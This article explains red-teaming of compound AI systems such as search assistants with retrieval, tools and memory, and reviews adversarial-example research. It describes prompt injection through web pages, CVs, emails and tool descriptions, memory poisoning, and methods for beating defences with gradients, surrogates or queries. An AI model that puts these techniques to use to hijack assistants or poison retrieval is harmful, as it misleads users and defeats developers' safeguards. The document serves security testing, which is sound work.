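# Red-teaming compound AI systems whose context depends on the attacker's input

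## How an attacker's input changes what a compound AI system reads

Red-teaming is attacking a system, usually before release, to find the ways it fails. For a chatbot made of a single language model, this mostly means writing prompts and reading the replies. Many AI products are now compound AI systems, which answer by combining a model with other parts, such as a search engine, tools, filters or stored memory. A search assistant, for example, may rewrite the user's question, fetch and rank web pages, consult a booking service and look up what the user said last month before a language model writes the reply.

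*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) says the term "compound AI system" first appeared in a 2024 post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes these systems as directed graphs. Each node is an operation, such as a model call, a document search or a call to an outside tool. Each link between nodes switches on or off depending on the user's query and on intermediate outputs, so the path through the system can differ from one query to the next even when the design hasn't changed.

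A model's context is everything it reads before it answers, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, retrieved documents, tool outputs and memories. In a compound system, an attacker can change the context as well as how the model responds to it. Most of the difficulty in testing these systems comes from the attacker's ability to change the context.

### One question, step by step

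Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a hotel near the beach, with airport transport, within walking distance of vegetarian restaurants. This example comes from Microsoft's documentation of agentic retrieval, a search pipeline it offers to developers, and the first steps below follow that product.

In the pipeline's first step, a language model reads the question and the conversation so far and splits the request into search queries, perhaps one about beach hotels, one about airport shuttles and one about restaurants. ChatGPT also typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries before it contacts a search provider, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search* quotes OpenAI as saying that this rewriting may also draw on saved memories. Hostile text can therefore change what the system looks for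 before any search happens, whether the user typed it or an earlier turn left it in the conversation (in a pasted email, say). Rewriting can also hinder an attacker. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cascade* that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own restrictions, often depend on an exact sequence of words, which a rewriting step breaks up.

The system next retrieves documents relevant to the query and gives them to a model to answer from, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In the usual design, as Chen and colleagues describe it, developers cut the documents into chunks and convert each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The system converts the query in the same way and selects the k chunks whose vectors are closest in direction to the query's, as measured by cosine similarity.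 Many systems add keyword matching. To be selected, an outsider's web page has to match queries that a model wrote and that the outsider never sees. If none of its chunks reaches the top k, the page can't affect the answer to this question. A chunk that is selected takes the place of another, so a hostile page can also keep a competitor's page out of the answer without mentioning it.

A reranker then rescores the retrieved chunks more carefully and reorders them. In a cost estimate in Microsoft's documentation, the index holds 10,000 chunks, the planning model writes three queries, and the reranker examines up to 50 chunks for each. It therefore rescores at most 150 chunks, or 1.5 per cent of the index, and the best of those go forward. A page stuffed with search terms might score well at retrieval but badly at reranking. Researchers have also used general language models such as GPT-4 as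 rerankers, in which case an attacker can try to influence the scoring directly through the text being scored.

Once the model has some hotel pages in its context, it may call a tool to check tonight's prices. The developer supplies a written description of an outside service and the inputs it takes. The model writes a request, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the context. The Model Context Protocol, an interface proposed by Anthropic, standardises this exchange. A sentence on a retrieved hotel page can influence which tool the model calls and what it asks for. A deceptive tool description can have the same effect without retrieval, since the description is already in the context. The tool's result may also contain text written by an outsider, such as a guest review. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an automated attacker that plants text in user prompts,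 tool descriptions, agent skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) and the surrounding environment.

The assistant may also save facts about the traveller for later, such as that they eat no meat. If text on a hotel page leads it to record, falsely, that the traveller prefers a certain chain, that entry can shape the search queries for the next trip, weeks after the page has disappeared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an attacker needs some route to the memory to do this, but the effect then lasts across sessions.

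Finally, the model writes the answer from the accumulated context. Some systems pass the answer through a guardrail, another model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The system then adds the answer to the conversation history, where the planning model reads it when the traveller asks the next question.

### Prompt injection, and who carries it out

A retrieved page can do harm by being false or one-sided, and it can do more if the model follows instructions written on it. Prompt injection is text placed in the material a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why it is so hard to prevent. Software can keep commands and data strictly apart in an ordinary database, but a language model receives one stream of text and predicts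 what comes next. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the developer's instructions and text from other people. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it. The model may comply, even though the candidate has never had access to the system.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes attackers by what they control. A user with "query access" attacks directly, for example by typing into a chat window. A third party with "resource control" attacks indirectly, by modifying a document or web page that the system will later take in. The user typically wants something the developer has forbidden, whereas the victim of a third-party attack is often the user. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports an indirect attack from mid-2025 called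 EchoLeak, in which emails containing engineered prompts could cause Microsoft Copilot to send out sensitive data with no action by the recipient.

The two attackers also face different problems. A user's words always reach the system, at least in rewritten form, and the user can see the reply and try again. An outsider has to write the page, email or tool description in advance, without knowing the question, and the text may never reach the model. But an outsider may not need the model to follow any instructions. A hotel owner who wants a recommendation, for example, only needs a page that the search stage finds and that leads the model to choose the hotel. One attacker can also have both roles, since even the weakest attacker that Banerjee and colleagues consider can send queries and add files to the document store.

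### The notation P(c|x) and J(x)

Call the attacker's chosen text x and the resulting context c. Searches, model outputs and stored data vary, so the same x can lead to different contexts, and P(c|x) is the probability of each one given x. NIST describes the same dependence in words: applications often build the context at runtime "in a query-dependent way" from external sources. A score s(x,c) measures how well the attack does once the model has that context. In the simplest case the score is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the attacker reaches the goal. The attacker looks for a text with a high average score:

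J(x) = E[s(x,c)], where c is drawn from P(c|x)

E is the expected value, which is the sum of the scores in each possible context, each multiplied by the probability of that context. When x is an outsider's page, c is the surrounding material plus the position, if any, where the page landed, and x fills that position. The average is then also taken over the questions users ask.

*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar objective for agents that operate a computer. It scores an injected text by the probability, over the machine's random final states, that the agent has completed both the attacker's goal and the user's own task. The ideal attack is the permitted text that maximizes this probability.

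Against a bare model the context is fixed. If c₀ is that context, J(x) is just s(x,c₀), and a change of wording matters only through the model's response. In a compound system a change from x to a new version x′ has two effects, which add up exactly:

J(x′) − J(x) = Σ P(c|x)·[s(x′,c) − s(x,c)] + Σ [P(c|x′) − P(c|x)]·s(x′,c)

Both sums run over all contexts. The first measures how the model's response changes with the context held fixed. The second measures how the context itself changes, and is zero for a model used on its own.

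In an invented example, a hotel's page reaches the context in 30 of 100 runs and wins the recommendation in half of those, so J is 0.15. The owner rewrites the page. The new version wins 80 per cent of the time when the model reads it, but it matches the search queries less well and reaches the context in only 10 of 100 runs. J falls to 0.08, with the first sum contributing +0.09 and the second −0.16. A frozen-context test, which places the text directly in the model's context, would show an improvement from 50 to 80 per cent even though success against the whole system had fallen by nearly half. A tester who works only on the bare model may also discard a slightly less persuasive version that the search stage would have found far more often.

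### What the attacker can see

The attacker has to search for a good x, and the difficulty of the search depends on the feedback available. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and internal states and can compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would raise or lower the score. With score-only access, the attacker submits inputs and receives the model's numerical scores for possible outputs, which may show that a failed attempt came closer than the last one. With output-only access, the attacker sees only the final text.

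An attacker's level of access can differ between parts of a compound system. An attacker may have a complete copy of a publicly released retrieval model but see only the outputs of the commercial model that writes the answers. The attacker in *SIR* can watch the agent's screen and actions but has no access to weights, gradients or token probabilities. Someone who leaves a review on a hotel's page may not see the answers that other people receive. Such attackers can question the assistant themselves, or develop the attack on a surrogate (a model or pipeline they control) and hope that it also works on the real system.

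### Randomness, discrete choices and stored state

Because J(x) is an average, a single run is weak evidence of its value. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. Even a hundred straight failures are consistent with a success rate of almost 3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is high for a system that answers a million questions a day. Testers also cannot always repeat a run. Microsoft does not guarantee that developers can reconstruct a past query or response exactly, because the sources may include live web data or files that only certain users can open.

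Attackers can respond by optimising for average success over many random changes, a method called expectation over transformation, but averaging takes many more queries. According to Nasr and colleagues, a well-known gradient-based attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process). That is 256,000 queries against a single model. Running each candidate through a full pipeline 20 times would take more than five million.

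Discrete choices cause a different problem. If the reranker examines only the top 50 chunks, someone who sees only the final answer can't detect that a chunk has climbed from 400th place to 51st, yet one more place would put it among the chunks the reranker examines. Software can train a single neural network by passing gradients back through its layers, but Lee and colleagues observe that compound systems contain non-differentiable steps, where this method fails. An automated attack may therefore show no progress for hours and stop just short of the cutoff.

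When a system stores state, one trial can affect the next. The context then depends on the memory m as well as on x, so P(c|x) becomes P(c|x,m), and each session may change m. If a tester runs a hundred trials in one account, early attempts may leave entries that help or spoil later ones. Wiping the memory before each trial prevents this, but the test then can't find attacks that plant an entry in one session and take effect in a later one. Similarly, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends judging whole trajectories because a series of actions can be harmful even when each one looks innocent.

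### What a failed attack leaves open

A system is resistant only if J(x) is low for every text x that an attacker could write, but a test estimates J only for the few texts that somebody tried. On a benchmark of computer-operating agents, a fixed, hand-written injection succeeded in 4 per cent of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and in none against Gemini 3.5 Flash. Xiong and colleagues then allowed up to ten attempts per case, with an attacker that learned from its failures, and succeeded in 24 and 28 per cent of 50 cases, respectively. They counted a success only when the agent also finished the user's task. These rates don't estimate J for any single text, because an attacker with ten attempts is more likely to succeed at least once by chance. Still, testing only the fixed injection would have revealed no successful attacks on the Gemini agent, which a more persistent attacker could hijack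 in more than a quarter of the cases.

Researchers testing image classifiers, AI search engines, document assistants and agents with memory have all faced the problem of telling whether a failed attack means the system is resistant or the test missed an attack that would work.

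## The 3D-printed turtle: attacks that survive random changes

In 2017 researchers disagreed about what failed attacks on image recognition implied for self-driving cars. The attacks used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. To make one, an attacker with full access to a classifier computes how each pixel affects the output and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely. Experiments in 2016 had shown that some of these images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed, at least when the camera faced the page squarely.

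Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, pointed out that a car's camera sees a sign from many distances and angles. They altered photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They ran YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects, on the new photographs. From 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs but only 29 per cent of the signs altered by an iterative attack. From 1.5 metres, it found 28 per cent of the unaltered signs and 27 per cent of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The alterations were too fine for the camera to resolve from further away. A coarser pattern, made to fool a sign classifier, worked better from 1.5 metres than from 0.5.

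Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact". But they had optimised each image for a single fixed view, so their experiment couldn't show whether such an example was possible.

About a week later, Athalye (2017) agreed in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website, that standard adversarial images are fragile. One altered photograph made a classifier mistake a tabby cat for a desktop computer, but enlarging it by 0.2 per cent restored the right answer. Athalye then optimised the photograph against many randomly rescaled copies at once, producing a single image that fooled the classifier at every scale in the chosen range. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the optimisation produced an image that survived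 those changes too.

### How expectation over transformation works

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general method, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations and changes of lighting. If x₀ is the original image, x the altered one and y the label that the attacker wants, the problem is to

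maximise E[log P(y|t(x))] subject to E[d(t(x), t(x₀))] < ε, with t sampled from T

P(y|t(x)) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y after transformation t. The distance d measures how different the altered and original images look, and ε limits the average difference. We compare the two images after transforming both, because people also see the object from some angle and in some light. In the notation of the previous section, t corresponds to the context c, and the score s(x,c) is log P(y|t(x)).

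In practice the researchers replaced the strict limit with a penalty. They subtracted λ·d from the score, where λ sets how heavily visible changes count. They measured d in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances correspond to roughly equal differences in the colours people see.

The attacker controls a solid object's texture, the pattern of colours on its surface. The computer samples a batch of 40 poses, each with its own angle, camera distance and background, and renders the object in each. For a given pose, every rendered pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the computer can calculate a gradient, which measures how changing the texture would change the classifier's output. It averages the 40 gradients, adjusts the texture slightly and repeats the process. Averaging tends to cancel out changes that help from one angle but hurt from another, so the changes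 that accumulate over the steps are those that help from most angles. Computing new poses is slow, so each batch reuses up to 32 old ones.

To make objects that would work outside the computer, Athalye and colleagues added random lighting, camera noise and colour errors to T. Their 3D printer reproduced colours poorly, and differently from one print to the next, so they multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 during the optimisation, without modelling the printer in detail.

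### What the printed objects achieved

The researchers attacked InceptionV3, a standard image classifier to which they had full access. They randomly picked "rifle" as the target label for a turtle and "espresso" for a baseball. They announced the printed objects on 31 October 2017 in *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects*, a post on the website of their research group, labsix. The table gives the share of views in which the classifier assigned each kind of label.

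| Test | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated changes | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 10 solid objects with 20 labels each, simulated poses | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, 100 photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, 100 photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of the same objects correctly every time. When it didn't call the altered turtle a rifle, it often chose a related label, such as revolver or holster. The researchers took the photographs by walking around the objects and moving them up and down, so the views weren't a random sample.

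Attacks that survived more kinds of change needed more visible alterations. The textures of the solid objects differed from their originals about a hundred times as much per pixel as the flat images did. If T is too wide, no solution exists. For example, no image can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes EOT as a layer that an attacker can add to many existing optimisation attacks. Researchers soon used it to make printable stickers that fool classifiers in any scene and to defeat defences that randomly alter images. Later work on poisoned documents averaged over chunk sizes in the same way.

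### When the context depends on the input

Repainting a turtle doesn't change the angle from which people photograph it, so Athalye and colleagues could sample their transformations without looking at x. But rewriting a hotel's web page can change which searches find it, where the reranker puts it and which other pages appear beside it.

The gradient of J(x), the attack's average score, shows what this does to the optimisation. Written out, J(x) is the sum of P(c|x)·s(x,c) over all contexts. Both factors depend on x, so the product rule gives

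∇J(x) = Σ P(c|x)·∇s(x,c) + Σ s(x,c)·∇P(c|x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change as x changes. Since ∇P(c|x) equals P(c|x)·∇log P(c|x), both sums can be written as averages over the contexts that the system produces:

∇J(x) = E[∇s(x,c)] + E[s(x,c)·∇log P(c|x)]

These are the small-edit versions of the two sums in the previous section. The response term, E[∇s(x,c)], holds the contexts fixed, and the context term is E[s(x,c)·∇log P(c|x)]. Ordinary EOT estimates only the response term. For the turtle, P(c|x) doesn't vary with x, so the context term is zero and the response term is the whole gradient.

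One might object that the picture reaching the classifier does depend on the texture. It does, but through a smooth formula that EOT can differentiate. An attacker could try to treat retrieval the same way, as a function of x and some random noise, but choosing the top k chunks is a non-differentiable step. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the optimiser would wrongly conclude that the edit has no effect on retrieval. (Words are discrete too. In text attacks the gradient applies to some numerical stand-in for the text, while the sums in the previous section work for any edit.)

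The same two terms appear in research on performative prediction, which studies models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) give the example of a bank that judges applicants by their number of open credit lines, which leads applicants to open more. They show that, in a simple mathematical case, an optimiser that ignores the context term settles, if at all, at exactly twice the best value. In *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026) compare the mistake to raising prices while ignoring the lost sales.

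### An edit that works too well on the reader

A small invented case shows how much the omission can cost an attacker. The hotel owner can edit a page with any strength a from 0 to 1. Stronger edits are more persuasive, and the page wins the recommendation with probability a if the model reads it. But they also make the page match travellers' searches less well, so the system retrieves it with probability 1 − 0.8a. The true success rate is

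J(a) = a(1 − 0.8a)

If the owner optimises only for the model that reads the page, the best choice is a = 1. This edit succeeds every time in a frozen-context test, but in only 20 per cent of runs of the real system, because the search stage doesn't find the page in the other runs.

Optimising the product J instead gives a = 0.625, where its slope, 1 − 1.6a, is zero. The system retrieves this milder page half the time, and the model then recommends the hotel in 62.5 per cent of cases, so the true success rate is about 31 per cent.

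At a = 1 the response term is +0.2, since more persuasion would help in the fifth of runs where the model reads the page. The context term is −0.8. The full gradient is therefore −0.6, so the owner would do better to weaken the edit, but ordinary EOT uses only the +0.2 and keeps strengthening it towards the limit. At a = 0.625 the two terms are +0.5 and −0.5, so the full gradient is zero.

A slightly harsher search stage would make the error more serious for a red team. If the page's chance of retrieval were 1 − a, the strongest edit would never reach the model. A tester who optimised only for the reader would see no successes and might call the real system resistant, even though an edit of strength 0.5 would succeed a quarter of the time.

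### The cost of sampling

Someone who tests the whole system has to estimate success rates from a limited number of runs. With n independent runs and a true success rate p, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(p(1−p)/n). If the true rate is 30 per cent, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 20 runs and 3 points with 200, so cutting it to a third takes roughly ten times as many runs.

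Errors this large can lead an attacker to choose the wrong page. The two edits above have true success rates of 20 and 31 per cent. If the owner tries each in 20 runs, the weaker edit succeeds more often about one time in six. With 200 runs each, this happens less than one time in a hundred.

Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use a formula that holds whatever the true rate is. To be within ψ of the truth with probability at least 1 − φ, it is enough to take

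n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

That means 738 samples for an error of at most 5 points with 95 per cent confidence. That many samples take little compute for an image classifier. Athalye and colleagues tested each of their 1,000 flat images under 1,000 random transformations, a million classifications in all. In a compound system, each sample requires a run of the whole pipeline. An attacker doesn't need such precision at every step, because errors partly average out over a long optimisation, but a tester needs it for the final figure.

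The context term is noisier than the response term. At a = 1 in the hotel example, a run in which the model reads the page contributes 1 to the estimate of the response term and −4 to that of the context term. Other runs contribute nothing to either. The spread is therefore four times as large for the context term, and estimating it to the same accuracy takes 16 times as many runs. Subtracting the average success rate from each score, a standard correction that Hamaguchi and colleagues also use, reduces this to nine times as many.

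Both figures assume that the owner knows how the edit affects the chance of retrieval, which an outsider usually doesn't. Hamaguchi and colleagues estimate this kind of dependence by slightly raising and lowering each adjustable quantity and observing how the data change. With this method, a page with 100 adjustable features would need 200 extra batches of runs for every optimisation step.

### Sampling the wrong distribution

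More runs don't help if their conditions differ from those the attack will face. Athalye and colleagues state that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the distribution the attacker chose.

The sceptics met this problem when they built their own attack. The turtle had fooled a classifier, which only has to label an image, whereas a detector must first find the object in a larger scene. In October 2017, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, the same group saw no evidence that a physical pattern could fool a detector. By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had made one that did, which they described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They averaged gradients over video frames in which a camera approached real stop signs, and produced three patterns. All three reliably fooled the Faster R-CNN detector when software inserted them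 into video frames. The researchers then printed the patterns, stuck them to a real sign and drove past. Two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which was much more extreme, worked better, though poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped. The optimisation had averaged over viewpoints and brightness but not over printing errors, which may explain why the digital results were so much better.

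Robotics researchers still see such gaps. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), adversarial patches had a larger effect in simulation than on physical robots, where the camera images contained more clutter, noise, motion blur and distortion. Even so, the robot failed in every physical trial with the patch.

When the real conditions are unknown, an attacker can train on a broad mixture of changes. Xu and Singh combined basic changes of colour, shape and spatial frequency, and found that the resulting patterns also survived changes not used in training, including fog and JPEG compression. A search assistant has no equally obvious set of basic changes, so a tester has to guess what travellers will ask. A wrong guess can make the test overstate or understate how many real questions a page would match.

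When the context depends on the input, sampled contexts also go out of date as the input changes. Athalye and colleagues could reuse most of their poses from one step to the next because a new texture didn't make the old poses any less likely. A red team that reuses contexts from one version of a page to test the next can't assume that those contexts are still as likely. In the hotel example, a very weak edit is retrieved almost every time. If the red team tested the strongest edit in contexts saved from the weak one, it would conclude that the strongest edit succeeds in nearly all runs, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

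Leaving out the context term doesn't always ruin an attack. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues used EOT to design a 25-centimetre square patch that disrupts robot arms. They sampled random rotations, brightness and contrast, and pasted the patch into scenes from recorded demonstrations. In any one scene, the patch's colours didn't affect where it appeared or which objects hid it, so the gradient had no context term. In the test, however, the robot's movements changed what its cameras saw next, so a patch that altered the first movement also altered the later views. The optimisation had ignored this effect.

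One version of the patch still cut the average share of tasks completed by FastWAM, the control model it was optimised against, from 95.5 to 32.5 per cent over 400 trials. A patch of random colours cut the share to 62.25 per cent. On LaWAM, a model not used in the optimisation, the same version cut the share from 99 to 36.75 per cent. One possible reason is that the effect that the optimisation ignored helped the attacker, since a robot that has gone slightly wrong soon faces scenes unlike the demonstrations it learned from. In the hotel example, the ignored effect worked against the attacker.

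The patch's effect depended heavily on its position. During optimisation, the patch always lay beneath the first object that the robot had to move. When Liu and colleagues instead placed the same version at three fixed spots on the table, FastWAM completed between 73 and 86 per cent of its tasks. A tester who tried only those spots would have greatly overestimated the robot's resistance to the attack.

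## The 2018 retest of image defences: attacks on pipelines without usable gradients

A tester can also overestimate a system's resistance because the attack searched in the wrong direction. Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient, and a defence that makes the gradient useless will stop them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that it can happen even when just as many altered images would still fool the classifier.

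Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested whether nine new defences depended on this effect. The defences came from papers at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, and their designers had argued that they held up against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking that results from how a defence works. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the designers' limits on how far an attacker could alter an image.

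### How the seven defences hid their gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a non-differentiable step. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices, so a gradient from a single run can be misleading. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, which can make a gradient extremely small or extremely large.

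The table shows the share of attacked images that the classifier still labelled correctly. The defences used different image collections, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

| Defence | What it does | Gradients | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
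| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images whose distances to their neighbours look unusual | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
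| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |

The designers of random resizing had tried an attack that optimised against a small, fixed set of random patterns. It worked only for those patterns, and accuracy stayed at 32.8 per cent. They dismissed averaging over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used a method called expectation over transformation to average over new random patterns drawn throughout the attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

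The two defences that survived both used adversarial training, in which developers attack a classifier during training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. The better one kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The effectiveness of adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80 per cent, but its designers had trained against a weak attack. The retest cut the figure to 30 per cent, lower than adversarial training achieved alone.

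### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a test has run into masked gradients:

- An attack that takes one step does better than an attack that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with full access.
- An attack still fails on some images when it may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none.
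- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

In each case a stronger attacker does no better than a weaker one, or fails at something that should be easy. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, since they can replace a cat with a dog. The original results for thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. An attack with full access to the model left accuracy at 80 per cent, but images made to fool a different model reduced it to 67 per cent.

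A red team could run a similar check on the hotel assistant by letting the attacker write every page that the system retrieves. If the attacker still can't get a hotel recommended, the attack probably needs work, and its failure against the real system is only weak evidence that the system is secure.

### Defences that had already passed adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and optimised against it. Almost no designers tested their image defences this way in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. To check whether the newer defences were sound, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen from leading conferences for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They circumvented all of them using only well-known techniques. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without working out how to adapt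 it.

One of the thirteen defences detected adversarial images by adding random noise to an image and checking whether the classifier's scores shifted suspiciously. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4 per cent of attacks, and it also did well when they tried expectation over transformation. Their attack averaged over the noise correctly, but it made the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label, and this unusual confidence made the image detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for the scores that an ordinary image of another class would produce. Detection fell to 17 per cent, and to zero once they averaged this new objective over the noise.

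*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) weakens Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. It presents a tool that assembles attacks from components of earlier ones and tunes them to each defence. On 24 defences, the tool matched or beat AutoAttack, a standard fixed set of attacks, and for ten of them it found between 3.0 and 50.8 per cent more adversarial examples. People still have to invent the components.

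According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in adaptive tests, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against kinds of change that the training left out. Other defences come with mathematical guarantees, but these typically cover only the smallest of the changes that a person wouldn't notice.

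### Top-k retrieval has no useful gradient

Suppose a search assistant gives its model the ten chunks most similar to a query. The hotel owner's page has a similarity of 0.71, and the tenth-best chunk has 0.74. An edit that raises the page's similarity to 0.73 changes nothing, but one that raises it to 0.75 puts the page into the context in place of another chunk, and the model may then write a quite different answer. The gradient is zero on both sides of the cutoff and doesn't exist at the cutoff.

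Attackers can get past a step that has no usable gradient by replacing it with a smooth approximation, estimating a gradient from queries, attacking a surrogate model, or searching without gradients. These methods need different kinds of access and fail for different reasons.

### A smooth substitute on the way back

A program computes a gradient by running the system forwards to get an output, then working backwards from that output and multiplying the rates of change of each step. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in the retest, runs the real system forwards but replaces the step that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation when working backwards.

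The approximation can be very crude for defences that clean up an image before classifying it. JPEG compression, for example, returns an image that looks much like the original, so the attacker can compute the classifier's gradient at the compressed image and apply it to the original as if compression had changed nothing. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

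For top-k retrieval, the attacker could replace the sharp cutoff with a smooth curve:

r(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s−τ)/T))

Here s is the page's similarity, τ is the cutoff and T controls how gradual the curve is. With T = 0.01, the curve at the owner's page has a slope of about 4.5, which the optimiser can follow to raise the similarity. With T = 0.001, the slope is practically zero, and the optimiser again has nothing to follow. With T = 0.1, the slope is useful, but the curve gives the page a 43 per cent chance of retrieval when the real chance is zero. Running the real search forwards keeps that error out of the attacker's results. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both directions made some attacks many times less effective and stopped others from working at all.

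BPDA needs the most access, because the attacker must have a copy of the retrieval model to calculate how a change of wording affects s, and must know or estimate the cutoff, which depends on competing pages. It also works badly when a system repeats a hard-to-approximate step many times. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) describes a defence that alters each incoming image by running a small attack on a second model. BPDA found adversarial images when this inner attack took one or two steps, but hardly any when it took more than four, because the approximation errors accumulated. A different attack might still have succeeded.

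### Gradients estimated from queries

An attacker who can run the system and read a numerical score can estimate a gradient without seeing inside. The attacker adds a small random change δ to the input, subtracts the same change, and compares the two scores. Over many random changes, the estimate is

gradient ≈ average of [J(x+δ) − J(x−δ)]·δ / (2σ²)

where σ is the typical size of each component of δ. Changes that raise the score pull the estimate in their direction, and changes that lower it push the other way.

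Tramèr and colleagues defeated a defence that added a top-k step to the classifier, keeping only the k largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image altered which values were kept, so the score jumped between small flat patches, and the ordinary gradient described only one of them. They instead estimated the average local gradient from 20,000 random changes to the image at each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. The defence's designers had reported 13.1 per cent accuracy for the basic version and 50 per cent with adversarial training. The new attack reduced these figures to 0 and 0.16 per cent.

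The flat patches in that classifier were so narrow that random changes crossed many edges, but retrieval can have much wider patches. Suppose that random rewordings of the hotel page shift its similarity by amounts normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Only about one rewording in 740 then closes the gap of 0.03, and the others produce no visible difference. If the standard deviation is 0.03, about one in six does, but changes that large may also spoil the page's message. Xiao and Zheng saw the same trade-off in their defence, where very small changes gave an estimate of zero and larger ones gave estimates that fluctuated wildly.

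An attacker can save queries by learning from earlier results. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack on document assistants that fits a smooth statistical model to the scores of the texts tried so far and follows that model's gradient. Each round tests at most one new text on the real system. The saving depends on how well the model predicts the scores of untested texts, and the attacker still needs some early tests to give different scores.

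### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker who optimises an attack on a surrogate model and then transfers it needs no access to the target during the optimisation. Transfer works well only if the surrogate makes similar mistakes to the target, and two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if their training started from different random values. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks on images typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks will usually fail to refute a claim that a defence keeps 50 per cent accuracy or less.

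Attacks on retrieval can transfer better. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), documents optimised against one retrieval model, the surrogate, reached the top ten results of five other models for an average of 64.7 per cent of queries. The rate was highest, at 72.8 per cent, for a model whose design resembled the surrogate's. A language model judged that the attack succeeded in the final answer in 34 to 44 per cent of cases. However, all the tests used the same document collection, so the attacker's surrogate had the right competing documents. An outsider attacking a commercial search engine would have to guess them.

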